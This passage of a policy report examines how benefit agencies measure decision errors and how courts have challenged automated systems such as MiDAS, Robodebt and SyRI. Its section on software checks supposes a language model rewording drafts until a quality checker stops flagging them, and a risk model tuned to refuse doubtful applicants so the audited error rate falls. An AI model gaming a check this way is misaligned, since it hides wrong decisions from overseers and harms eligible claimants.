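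These differences are large, but analysts chose whether to use Insight. Careful analysts may have been more likely to try it, or analysts may have used it mostly on straightforward cases. The appeals office also tested two of the flags and found that more than 86% of the warnings were correct, so up to one in seven was a false alarm. That figure doesn't show how many errors the flags missed.

Insight was meant to prevent errors at the hearing level, where staff write the decisions. The auditors could not determine whether it had improved the drafts or reduced remands there, because the agency had not collected the necessary data. The agency had introduced the program at five sites first, and could have compared their results with those of offices that did not yet have it. Of the 274 users who answered the auditors' survey, 74% found the flags useful, while 71 people commented that the information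 was inaccurate or that the flags needed improvement. The agency's policy office had not checked whether the flags matched its policies. Officials agreed to arrange that check and to develop better measures.

Glaze and colleagues wrote in 2022 that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy and remands were still limited. A federal catalogue entry for *INSIGHT*, updated in March 2025, describes it as using machine learning to analyse hearing and Appeals Council decisions. This suggests the agency still had the program then, but does not show how widely staff used it in 2025 and 2026 or whether it made their decisions more accurate.

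### What makes a review effective

The Administrative Conference of the United States first urged agencies to adopt statistical quality control in 1973, drawing on Mashaw's work. It renewed the advice in December 2021 in Recommendation 2021-10, after Ho, Marcus and Ray studied agencies' practices. They explain the recommendation in *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice*, published in The Regulatory Review. The recommendation is not binding, and it leaves most of the design to each agency because examining patents is very different from deciding disability claims. It asks agencies to consider who should review decisions and for how long, how to protect the reviewers' independence, how to choose cases, and how to give feedback. It also asks agencies to disclose how their systems work and to consider releasing anonymized data.

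The veterans' experiment suggests that reviewers' independence matters a great deal. Reviewers will find it hard to be strict if their findings become their employer's score. An outside auditor could produce the score, or an agency could divide the work between two teams. One team would check a random sample of finished decisions to estimate the error rate, and report to someone who is not judged on the result. The other would help staff correct drafts, and would lose nothing by finding many mistakes.

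An agency needs random samples to estimate its error rate, but they are an inefficient way to find errors to fix. If it suspects that one office misreads a rule, it should review that office's cases. It then has to keep those cases out of its accuracy rate, or the rate will fall whenever reviewers look harder for problems. Reviewing only approvals or only refusals creates a different distortion, because it misses mistakes in the other kind of decision.

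Reviewers' feedback needs a written reply from the judge. If judges can ignore a memo without explanation, as they could at the Board before 2024, the agency can't tell whether they disagreed, forgot or were too busy. Written replies would also help reviewers, who may learn that judges reject some of their criticisms for good reasons.

Publishing an accuracy rate does not make it trustworthy. The Board's figure was public for years, but it took freedom of information requests, nearly 600,000 case records and a former head of the review office to show how little it meant. An agency could make this scrutiny much easier by publishing its definition of an error, its sample size, the number of errors staff corrected, and what appeal bodies later found in the same decisions.

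Finally, agencies can test whether their reviews improve decisions. The Board already selected drafts for review at random, so it could have compared reviewed and unreviewed decisions at any time for little more than the cost of the analysis.

### When software can check every decision

An agency with software like Insight can check every draft before the letter goes out, including all the decisions about a small group, few of which would appear in a random sample. Newer language models could also search the whole file for evidence that the draft leaves out, which would be cheap at the prices assumed earlier.

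Quality-control software makes mistakes too. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions, 5% of them wrong, and the software flags 80% of the wrong decisions but also 5% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong decisions | Correct decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40,000 | 47,500 | 87,500 |
| Not flagged | 10,000 | 902,500 | 912,500 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

More than half of the flags are false alarms, even though the software classifies about 94% of all decisions correctly. If reviewers could tell the real errors from the false alarms, they would cut the error rate from 5% to 1%. At 10 minutes a case, checking only the flagged decisions would take about seven full-time reviewers, compared with 83 to check every decision. But if the reviewers trusted the software and reversed every decision it flagged, they would correct 40,000 mistakes and create 47,500 new ones,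 leaving the agency with more wrong decisions than before.

Social Security avoided this danger with another model, which estimated how likely pending claims were to succeed. The model was not very accurate. It marked about 10% of cases as likely approvals, though only 2.5–3% were usually approved in full. But the agency used it only to choose which cases staff should take first, and did not show its predictions to the people who decided those cases. A wrong prediction could therefore delay someone's case, but it could not influence the judge.

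A checker can also share the faults of the system it checks. If programmers enter the same wrong income limit in both the decision software and the checking software, the resulting errors will pass. Insight compares a decision with the agency's policies, so it could not detect an unlawful policy. It also could not have helped the worker with epilepsy in the earlier example, whose file was consistent but left out most of the seizures.

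The incentives that undermined the Board's reviews would also remain. Managers who want a better accuracy rate could make the software less sensitive. If a language model writes the drafts, it could reword a passage until the software stops flagging it, without anyone reconsidering the claim. Both would reduce the number of flags without reducing the number of wrong decisions.

An agency that checks every decision by software still needs people to check a random sample by hand, and the sample must include decisions the software passed. In the example, about 1 in 90 unflagged decisions is wrong. Estimating that rate to within half a percentage point would take about 1,700 cases, roughly as many as the agency needed when it had no software. The reviewers should not know which cases the software flagged, since people tend to agree with a computer's advice.

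The agency could also test whether the flags help by hiding them from staff in a random set of cases until the draft is finished. Independent reviewers would then compare those drafts with ones written with the flags visible from the start. To avoid harming anyone, staff could look at the hidden flags after finishing each draft and correct any mistakes before sending the letter.

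## What happens when quality control counts only some errors?

The Board of Veterans' Appeals reported an inflated accuracy rate because its reviewers overlooked mistakes. Strict reviewers can produce an equally misleading rate if they check only some decisions or count only some kinds of error. American welfare programmes have measured errors this way for decades, and large sums of money have depended on the results.

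### Penalties for paying but not for refusing

Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) was the main US cash-welfare programme until 1996. States ran it, and the federal government paid more than half of the benefits. GAO's *Issues and Alternatives for Reforming Quality Control Systems* (1986) describes the programme's quality control, which began in 1973. Every month, each state drew a random sample of families on welfare. Reviewers contacted the families and their sources of income, checked their assets and worked out what they should have received. Federal officials then repeated some of these reviews.

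The result was a payment error rate, the share of benefit money that went to ineligible families or exceeded what eligible families were due. If the rate was above a limit, the federal government could withhold its share of the excess. Maryland persuaded a court in 1976 that the first limits were arbitrary, but Congress later set a stricter one, which reached 3% in fiscal 1984.

States also had to sample their refusals, but faced no penalty for wrongful ones. The anthropologist Dehavenon (1990) reported in *Charles Dickens Meets Franz Kafka* that reviewers also checked refusals much less thoroughly than payments. They investigated payments in the field, but for refusals they read only the office's file and considered only the reason it had given. If the office refused a family for missing an appointment, the refusal counted as correct even if the family was poor enough to qualify. A payment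 could count as an error even if the office had decided correctly based on what it knew at the time. Dehavenon concluded that an office in doubt had "nothing to lose, and everything to gain, from denying benefits".

The definition of an error also varied between programmes. AFDC reviewers counted a penalisable error if a file lacked evidence that a family had met certain requirements, such as providing a social security number, but reviewers for Medicaid and food stamps did not.

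AFDC's measured error rate fell from 16.5% in 1973 to 6.5% in 1983. GAO attributed part of the fall to new definitions of error and simpler rules, and could not tell how much was due to the threat of penalties. Some of the improvement was probably real, though. The federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found that the threat made states concentrate on errors. The successful states had local plans for correcting specific mistakes and a network for telling front-line staff about policy changes.

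### How welfare offices responded

Evelyn Brodkin and Michael Lipsky examined the system in a 1983 article, *Quality Control in AFDC as an Administrative Strategy*. Dehavenon cites their figures from Boston, where 80% of the procedural refusals that reached a hearing in 1980 were overturned. A procedural refusal is made for a reason such as a missed appointment or a missing document, rather than for having too much money. The 80% figure covers only people who appealed.

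In Dehavenon's own figures for New York City, the number of families and individuals on welfare rose by 17% between 1975 and 1986, but the number of times the city closed a case for administrative reasons rose from 72,660 a year to 191,280. These made up about three-quarters of all closings. Many people later got their benefits back, but only after weeks or months without them.

The city did not record how many of these people were still eligible. A Michigan study found that 93.7% of the families who lost benefits for failing to comply with mail reporting requirements were eligible when the state closed their cases. In New York, hearing judges upheld the city in only 11% of cases in 1986.

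It is harder to show that quality control caused the closings. Most of New York's increase had happened by 1977, just after the city nearly went bankrupt, so the city had its own reasons to cut spending. Dehavenon also cites a finding that procedural rejections were 15 times as likely in AFDC as in SSI, which had no such penalties. The comparison is suggestive, but SSI serves elderly and disabled people, whose circumstances probably change less often than those of families with a parent looking for work.

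The city's later reforms suggest that many closings had little to do with need. When the city began printing reminders on benefit receipts in 1988, missed appointments fell from 25% to 17%. It also stopped closing cases over unreturned questionnaires or merely because the post office had returned a letter. The city estimated that the three changes together prevented more than 3,000 closings a month.

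The National Academy of Sciences studied the system at Congress's request and supported penalties for underpayments and wrongful refusals as well as overpayments. It also recommended that reviewers judge an office by what it knew when it made the decision. Congress had suspended collection of the penalties, and states owed more than $1 billion.

### Food assistance today

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, helps more than 40 million people in a typical month. Its quality control still works in much the same way. States re-check a random sample of households that received benefits, and federal reviewers re-check part of that sample. Federal rules in the eCFR require reviewers to withdraw from any case if they took part in the decision or discussed it with staff who did.

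SNAP's payment error rate is broader than AFDC's because it includes underpayments. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, gives the example of a state that issues $10 million in benefits in a month. The state pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays eligible ones by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000. These errors total $600,000, so the error rate is 6%. The rate doesn't count wrongful denials, so it would still be 6% if the state had also wrongly refused other families $1 million in benefits.

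The error rate can also change because of how errors are counted, even if benefits stay the same. In 2022, reviewers began to count a household's entire benefit as an overpayment when the office had made certain procedural errors, even if the household was eligible and got the right amount. CBPP's *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System* explains that this contributed to the higher rates reported that year.

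A separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers households that a state refuses, suspends or removes from the programme. The national rate was 43.81% in fiscal 2024, according to NCDHHS's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2024) explains that the rate also covers late decisions and unclear notices, so it is not the share of households wrongly refused. A state that correctly refuses someone in a confusing letter still makes an error. Georgia had the highest rate, at 82.3%, but that figure does not show how many families there went without food assistance they were entitled to.

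Under a law that Congress passed in July 2025, a state's costs will depend on its payment error rate but not on this second measure. The federal government has always paid for SNAP benefits in full. From October 2027, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | None |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
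| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The national SNAP payment error rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments, according to USDA (2026). The rate was 10.93% the year before. Only ten states were below 6% in 2025, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025*. For the first year of payments, states can use either their 2025 or their 2026 rate.

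The amount a state pays jumps sharply from one band to the next. A state that issues $2 billion a year in benefits would pay $100 million with an error rate of 6.1% and nothing with a rate of 5.9%. The difference between those rates is only $4 million in errors, and it could easily come from chance variation in the sample. The law also lets states with rates of about 13.3% or more start paying later, so a state just below that level could delay its payments by making a few more errors.

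### What states are doing about it

APHSA (2026), an association of state human services agencies, reports that states have begun to change their policies and operations in response. It notes that the 2025 rates mostly reflect decisions made before the law passed. The 2026 rates are due in mid-2027, so it is too early to tell whether states have become more accurate or have simply refused more people.

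*Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026) reports early results from modelling the public quality-control data. A state could use such a model to decide which applications need a second look, which might prevent many honest mistakes. However, payment error records cover only households that received benefits, so a model trained on them has examples of overpaid and underpaid households but none of wrongly refused families.

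### The judges who granted too many claims

One-sided review can also put pressure on judges. In 1980 Congress was concerned that administrative law judges were granting too many disability claims that state offices had refused, and that their approval rates varied too much. It passed the Bellmon Amendment, which required the government to start reviewing some of the judges' decisions without waiting for an appeal.

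A 1982 Social Security Administration report described a sample of cases that the Appeals Council decided again after judges had ruled on them. The Council refused 37% of the claims the judges had granted and granted 21% of those they had refused. Judges approved about 62% of claims in fiscal 1981. At that rate, the Council would dispute 23 approvals and 8 refusals in every 100 decisions. There was good reason to look harder at approvals, since nobody appeals against them, but about a quarter of the disagreements would still have been over refusals.

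At first the agency reviewed only approvals, and it selected judges for review if they granted at least 70% of claims. *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler*, a 1984 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts that the agency put 106 judges, about 13% of the total, under review. An official memo warned of "other steps" if a judge's performance did not improve. The performance plan for Louis Hays, the official in charge, listed lower approval rates as an objective, though he said his aim was better decisions. One judge testified that he felt compelled to practise "defensive adjudication". In 1982 the agency began selecting judges by how often the Appeals Council corrected their approvals, and in 1983 it added some refusals to the reviews.

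Judges' approval rate fell from 61.8% in fiscal 1981 to 54.5% in fiscal 1983, then returned to 61.5% by 1986, after the targeting had ended. At the 1981 rate, about 14,000 more people would have won in 1983 alone. GAO's *Social Security's Bellmon Reviews* (1989) could not establish whether the reviews caused the fall, because the economy, the medical criteria and the law had also changed.

Three federal courts criticised the programme for different reasons. The judges' association sued first, in the District of Columbia. The court found that the agency's "unremitting focus on allowance rates" had created an unfair atmosphere and might have influenced close cases, but it dismissed the lawsuit because the agency had already stopped targeting individual judges.

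In *Barry v. Heckler* (1985), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California went further and held that the programme had violated due process, because it put pressure on judges to refuse claims and encouraged the Appeals Council to look for reasons to reverse generous decisions. The case concerned a carpenter who had suffered a heart attack. A judge had awarded him benefits, but the Council took them away.

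In the Ninth Circuit's *W.C. v. Otis R. Bowen* (1987), claimants in Washington state won their benefits back. The court held that the agency should have consulted the public before starting the programme, because the programme changed policy and affected people's rights. The court also accepted a lower court's finding that judges had refused close cases they might previously have granted. By this reasoning, an agency may need to consult the public before changing whose decisions it audits, even if the rules on who qualifies stay the same.

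From 1984, the agency mainly reviewed a random sample of approvals. The Appeals Council reversed or sent back 529 of the 5,860 approvals it sampled in fiscal 1985, but GAO found that 434 of those claimants eventually got benefits. Courts upheld only 12 of the 136 reversals that claimants challenged. Many of the "errors" the Council found were therefore at least debatable.

### How refusing people can improve the score

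An invented example shows why an agency should measure both kinds of error. A food programme receives 100,000 applications and pays each household it approves $200 a month. It refuses 20,000 households that clearly don't qualify. It approves another 70,000 that look straightforward, but 2,800 of them are ineligible. The remaining 10,000 are doubtful, perhaps because their income varies or a document is missing. Of these, 7,000 are eligible and 3,000 are not.

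The agency can approve all the doubtful cases, refuse them all, or investigate each one. Suppose its investigators get 90% of them right, whether or not the household is eligible.

| Doubtful cases | Households paid | Payment error rate | Eligible households refused | Total wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | 80,000 | 7.25% | 0 | 5,800 |
| Refuse all | 70,000 | 4.00% | 7,000 | 9,800 |
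| Investigate | 76,600 | 4.05% | 700 | 3,800 |

Refusing every doubtful case gives the lowest payment error rate but the most wrong decisions. Investigating those cases is much more accurate, but it costs money and makes the published rate slightly worse. Under the SNAP rules, approving everyone would cost the state $9.6 million a year, or 5% of $192 million in benefits. Refusing everyone would cost the state nothing, but eligible families would lose $16.8 million.

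The agency therefore needs to sample refusals as well as approvals, and investigate them as thoroughly. It should count a refusal as wrong if the household was eligible, even if the office followed its procedures. In the example, 23% of refusals would be wrong if the agency refused every doubtful case, compared with 3% if it investigated those cases. Rewards and penalties should depend on the error rates for both approvals and refusals.

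Checking refusals is hard because people who receive nothing have little reason to help a reviewer. The agency could give them a reason by promising to pay anyone reviewers find eligible. It should also count wrongful refusals at least as heavily as overpayments, because a state can often recover an overpayment from later benefits, but back payments come too late for a family that has already gone hungry.

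### Tuning software to the audited measure

An AI system could end up applying the "refuse all" policy without anyone intending it. Suppose a state uses a model to estimate how likely each application is to lead to a payment error. Applicants who score above a cut-off must send extra documents within ten days or be refused. The developers test different cut-offs on past cases and choose one that brings the payment error rate below 6%. A stricter cut-off will usually look better, because it removes more doubtful cases from the group that reviewers sample.

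Many of the people refused would be eligible but unable to get a letter from a landlord or employer in time. An auditor who checked only the procedure would mark these refusals as correct, as reviewers did in AFDC. The model could also predict payment errors very accurately, so testing its predictions would not reveal the problem.

The pressure on the disability judges became public partly because the agency had put its plans in a memo and the judges objected. A cut-off score in a settings file is easier to miss, so the state should record what its developers were trying to minimise, which cut-offs they considered and how many eligible people each would have excluded.

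To get that last figure, staff would have to investigate a random sample of applications at every score, including those from people who did not send the extra documents, before the state started using the system. Once the system was running, they would need to keep investigating a sample of refusals. These checks would still miss people who saw the list of required documents and never applied. To find them, the state would have to survey poor households that do not receive benefits.

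## Can courts correct a whole decision system?

An agency that measures the wrong errors, or none, is unlikely to fix its process without outside pressure. Some of that pressure comes from systemic challenges, which are lawsuits that attack a whole decision process instead of a single decision, such as *Chianne D.*, the case over Florida's Medicaid letters. Judges in several countries have now heard systemic challenges to automated systems, and these cases give some idea of which faults a court can find and how long it takes to stop them.

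### Michigan's accusations of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS in October 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with the benefits people had claimed, and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose figures didn't match. The software had no means of judging intent. If someone didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 by post, it recorded that they had deliberately lied. People who answered could still trigger a finding of fraud by picking certain multiple-choice options, even if they indicated that any mistake was unintentional.

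MiDAS usually made these findings at night, then billed people for the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times as much. Anyone who didn't appeal within 30 days and didn't pay could lose their tax refund and part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo's questionnaire appeared in her online account in May 2014, ten months after her benefits stopped, and she didn't answer it. A year later the agency billed her for $34,475, of which $28,380 was the penalty. It sent her two notices with the same title and form number. In one it explained why she had not been entitled to the money, and in the other it accused her of misleading the agency, without explaining why it thought she had done so on purpose.

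The often-repeated figure that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time comes from an early review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Another common figure, 92%, is the reversal rate for appealed fraud findings. The state auditor found that only 8% of them survived, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The best evidence is in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers a staff review of all the fraud penalties from those two years that nobody had appealed.

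| Who made the original finding | Unappealed cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,100 wrong findings, or 70% of the total. Appeals had corrected little by comparison, resolving only 4,955 other cases. This is a rare measurement of the error rate among people who never complained. Investigators seem to have helped, although the software may have sent them a different kind of case. They still accepted a great many false accusations. In most of the reversed cases, the person had received too much money but had not intended fraud.

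Many of the other errors came from averaging. In one batch of reversals, the agency had averaged people's quarterly wages in 72% of cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Suppose someone claims benefits for the first eight weeks of a quarter, then finds a job and earns $1,300 a week for the last five. The employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. Averaged over the quarter's 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so the person appears to have been working while claiming to be unemployed.

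Three lawsuits dealt with different parts of this. The first, *Zynda*, sought to stop the practice. In January 2017 a federal judge approved a settlement that halted collection until staff had reviewed each case, according to the Associated Press (2017). By then the agency had switched off the automatic findings, in August 2015, and the US Department of Labor had concluded that November that the practice broke federal rules. According to a second opinion in Cahoo's case, also from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, staff had warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often.

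Cahoo and others sued officials and contractors for damages in 2017. The contractors argued that MiDAS had not made some of the decisions alone because staff had taken part. The judge answered that staff had to apply the same decision trees as the software. But the court refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone else affected, and they then lost against the two remaining supervisors. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Sutton (2023) wrote for the appeals court that the few plaintiffs left had not shown a breach of clearly established law, which American plaintiffs must do to get damages from individual officials.

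Grant Bauserman sued the state of Michigan in state court. He had protested in time against a $19,910 bill from the Unemployment Insurance Agency, but the agency took his tax refund anyway, then admitted three months later that he had done nothing wrong. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can claim damages from the state for breaches of due process under Michigan's constitution, unless there is another adequate remedy. By contrast, the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) notes that the US Supreme Court had just all but ended such claims under the federal constitution.

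The state settled for $20 million, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records the final approval. The system had wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but only those who had lost money without a hearing could claim, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Bridge Michigan reported that just over 3,000 people were expected to share the money after nearly nine years of litigation. That averages less than $7,000 each before legal costs.

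### Care budgets in Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho sets a yearly home care budget for each of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor visits and records how much help the person needs with tasks such as eating and using the toilet. Software then starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of where she lived.

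Participants sued in January 2012 after the state cut their budgets. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the participants' lawyers at the ACLU of Idaho, the state at first refused to disclose the formula because it was a trade secret. The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014) reports that, in the early rulings, Judge B. Lynn Winmill blocked the cuts because the notices listed factors that might have affected a budget without explaining which ones had, and that he then extended the order to everyone in the programme.

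The lawyers then used the court's power to make the state hand over documents and answer questions under oath. According to Winmill's ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016), they found that the state had started with 3,512 people's records but could use only 733 to build the formula. The state threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong, and many of the rest had unmatched identity numbers or missing assessments. One record showed a budget of $24 million. The ruling puts the loss at 66%, which seems to leave out the first 1,300 records. Including them, the loss was 79%.

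The state replied that its final sample was still statistically significant and that the average participant spent less than their budget. Winmill thought that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found, and that "averages do not negate specifics". The state's own staff estimated that the formula gave too little to up to 10% or 15% of people, which would be several hundred, but nobody had checked the actual number. Staff had raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed on request, but the state had since abolished those reviews, and the officials who heard appeals could not change a budget.

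Winmill held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as quoted in ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers told the ACLU that he ordered regular testing and updates and better data. In a further ruling, *Partial Declaratory Judgment*, Winmill (2016) declared that people could inspect and copy budget records, including electronic ones. The two sides settled that year. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps a judge carry out an order, because Idaho still had no fair replacement. The state still had no fair replacement by November 2025.

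Arkansas had a similar programme but lost on a simpler ground. Nurses there had used their own judgement to set a disabled person's hours of home care. In January 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and gave everyone in a group the same number of hours. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and several others sued a year later, after losing 43% of their hours on average.

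Their lawyers found that the software used a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes, and that an error in how it handled cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong hours. But Ledgerwood's case was decided on whether the agency had properly consulted the public. State law required it to announce a new rule and take comments, and its announcement had not made clear that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the state in November 2017, and the trial judge made the ban permanent in May 2018. The case was much quicker than Idaho's because the court didn't have to decide whether the algorithm worked well. For the same reason, the ruling would have allowed the state to consult the public and then adopt the same algorithm.

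### Scores that nobody could check

The Houston school district used a private company's software to score teachers by comparing their pupils' test results with what a statistical model predicted. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers whose scores marked them as ineffective. The teachers' union sued in 2014. The company treated its program as a trade secret. The union's expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but was still unable to reproduce the scores. The district did not check the scores. It also refused to correct individual mistakes, because rerunning the analysis for one teacher could change everyone else's score.

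In 2017 a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, ruled that the union could take its due process claim to trial because teachers had no way to tell whether their scores were right. He rejected the argument that the scores were too inaccurate for any rational employer to use, reasoning that the constitution lets governments rely on fairly blunt tools. Smith also saw no need to make the company reveal its secrets. He thought a public body that can't explain a secret algorithm well enough for due process should stop using it for such decisions. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

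A Dutch court took a similar approach in a case about SyRI, a system that combined data from several public authorities to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government used it in only a few places, mostly poorer neighbourhoods, and did not disclose the risk model or the factors it relied on. Several civil-society groups sued in 2018. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law offered too few safeguards for such an intrusive system and that neither the court nor the public could check how it worked.

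The groups didn't have to find anyone whom SyRI had wrongly flagged. That is a large advantage over Idaho's method, which took years of document requests and expert analysis. The disadvantage is that nobody learned how accurate SyRI was. The government did not appeal, but in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on sharing data between authorities, which critics call "Super SyRI".

### Rules that were wrong for everyone

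Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake as Michigan's wage averaging, on a much larger scale. From 2016, the government took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what they had reported while on benefits. If the figures differed, it generally treated the person as overpaid unless they could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The automated system could raise about 20,000 debts a week, as many as staff had previously raised in a year.

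Carney was a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, and ruled against some of these debts himself in 2017. The government did not appeal against such rulings, and the tribunal published only its second-level decisions, so other people with the same sort of debt did not learn of them. Carney calculates that about one false debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal.

In February 2019, lawyers from Victoria Legal Aid brought a test case in the Federal Court for Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. The government recalculated her debt, found she owed nothing and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. The same lawyers then sued on behalf of Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken. In November 2019 the government conceded that averaged income could not prove her debt, and the court declared the debt unlawful.

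Amato's case ended about five months after she sued, but by then the scheme had been running for more than three years. The class action that followed took much longer. The government had to repay or cancel A$1.75 billion, and the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026.

In 2023 a Royal Commission, an official inquiry with power to summon witnesses, reported facts that the lawsuits had not uncovered, including that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the plan was unlawful. Parliament has since replaced the tribunal, and the new one's leaders can refer a recurring fault to ministers and department heads. The agency concerned then has three months to report what it has done. The first referral was about how officials matched earnings to benefit periods. The advisory council that received it declined to hold an inquiry, but the department suspended recovery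 of the affected debts.

Carney thinks these reforms are a real improvement but depend too heavily on someone bringing an appeal. For example, the department itself, rather than the new tribunal, discovered that another automated system had been unlawfully penalising jobseekers since April 2022. From 10 December 2026, organisations will have to disclose that they use software for significant decisions, but not how it works. The government also rejected the Commission's recommendation to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, which had helped to hide how Robodebt worked.

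Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, had an obvious fault. The software adds up a person's wages for each monthly assessment period, ignores a fixed amount for some claimants, such as parents, and reduces the benefit by a percentage of the rest. Danielle Johnson, a single mother, was paid on the last working day of the month. When a weekend made her payday earlier, the software counted two salaries in one period and none in the next.

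Suppose someone earns £1,000 a month, the first £300 does not count, and each further pound cuts their benefit by 63p. They normally lose £441 of benefit a month, or £882 over two months. If both salaries fall in one period, they lose £1,071, because they get the £300 allowance only once. The timing of their pay alone leaves them £189 worse off.

In *Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled for four working mothers. Ministers argued that changing the software would be expensive and that the system needed clear rules. Lady Justice Rose accepted that judges should rarely interfere with such choices, but found that no reasonable minister would have refused to fix this problem, which was predictable and affected many people. New rules from November 2020 allow officials to move a salary into the right period.

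But a year later, in *Pantellerisco*, the court ruled against a woman who was paid every four weeks. The software usually counted only four weeks' pay in a calendar month, so she seemed to earn too little to escape a cap on benefits. The judges thought this followed from a policy choice that ministers were entitled to make. Carney describes the government's case for leaving Universal Credit alone as a "too big to fail" argument. *Johnson* shows that the argument doesn't always succeed, but claimants have a better chance if the court can order a small repair.

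### Would a clear letter have been enough?

Clear letters would have helped a lot in Michigan. If people had been told that MiDAS assumed they earned $500 in a week when they had no job, many would have recognised the mistake, and more would have replied if they had been told that silence would count as fraud. A clear letter might also have exposed Robodebt's averaging, but people would still have had to find old payslips, and they would not have learned from it that the government's own lawyers had doubted the scheme.

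In Idaho, better letters would have solved only the first problem. A woman given a perfect explanation could have learned that her living arrangements added $8,881.87 to her budget, but not that this amount came from 733 usable records or that the state had never tested whether the budgets were adequate. Ledgerwood's letter could have listed his assessment answers without revealing that the programmers had mishandled his condition, because finding that error required comparing the code with the published design.

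Houston's teachers already had their scores, and more detail would have helped them little without the other teachers' data. Johnson had all the information she needed, but her problem was the rule, so she needed a body with the power to overturn it. A right to reasons is most useful when the fault is in the facts of an individual case, and less useful when it is in the data or the rule.

### Getting a whole system into an American court

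Some American statutes restrict what courts may review. In *McNary v. Haitian Refugee Center* (1991), farm workers applying for legal residence complained that immigration officials gave them no competent interpreters and kept no record of interviews. The governing statute limited review of a decision on an application, but the US Supreme Court held that this limit did not cover a challenge to the way the agency handled all applications. An individual appeal would have been almost useless, because the judge would have seen only the inadequate record the workers were complaining about.

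*Bowen v. City of New York* (1986) concerned Social Security's practice of refusing disability benefits to people with serious mental illness under an unpublished presumption that they could do unskilled work. The Supreme Court let people join the case even if they had missed the deadline to appeal, because they could not have known why they had lost. The same reasoning would apply to someone who discovers years later that a hidden rule in a computer program decided their claim.

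The Court has been much less willing to let people sue over how well a federal programme performs. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), conservation groups said that officials were failing to protect public land from off-road vehicles. The Court ruled that people can use the general law on federal agencies to compel only a specific action that the agency has a legal duty to take. It reasoned that judges would otherwise end up running the agency day to day. A claimant could therefore challenge an unlawful income limit in a federal programme, but could not easily ask a court to order the agency to make fewer mistakes. The limit does not apply to constitutional claims against state and local governments, which may partly explain why the best-known American cases about benefit algorithms are against states.

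In 2007 two organisations sued, complaining that veterans waited too long for mental-health care and for decisions on disability claims. Taking a claim to a Board decision took about 4.4 years, and about 84,450 veterans were on waiting lists for mental-health services. A panel of federal appeal judges sided with the veterans in 2011. Kozinski, dissenting in *Veterans for Common Sense v. Eric K. Shinseki*, complained that the ruling made a trial judge the department's "reluctant commandant-in-chief". He relied on another court's decision that an average delay injures no one in particular. Veterans are harmed by delays in their own claims, which can move quickly even when the average delay is long, or stall when it is short.

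A larger panel reversed most of the ruling in 2012. It held that Congress had barred ordinary federal courts from reviewing these delays, because that would require examining how the department had treated individual veterans. Veterans gained a limited alternative in 2017, when another appeals court ruled in *Monk v. Shulkin* that the specialised veterans' court can hear class actions.

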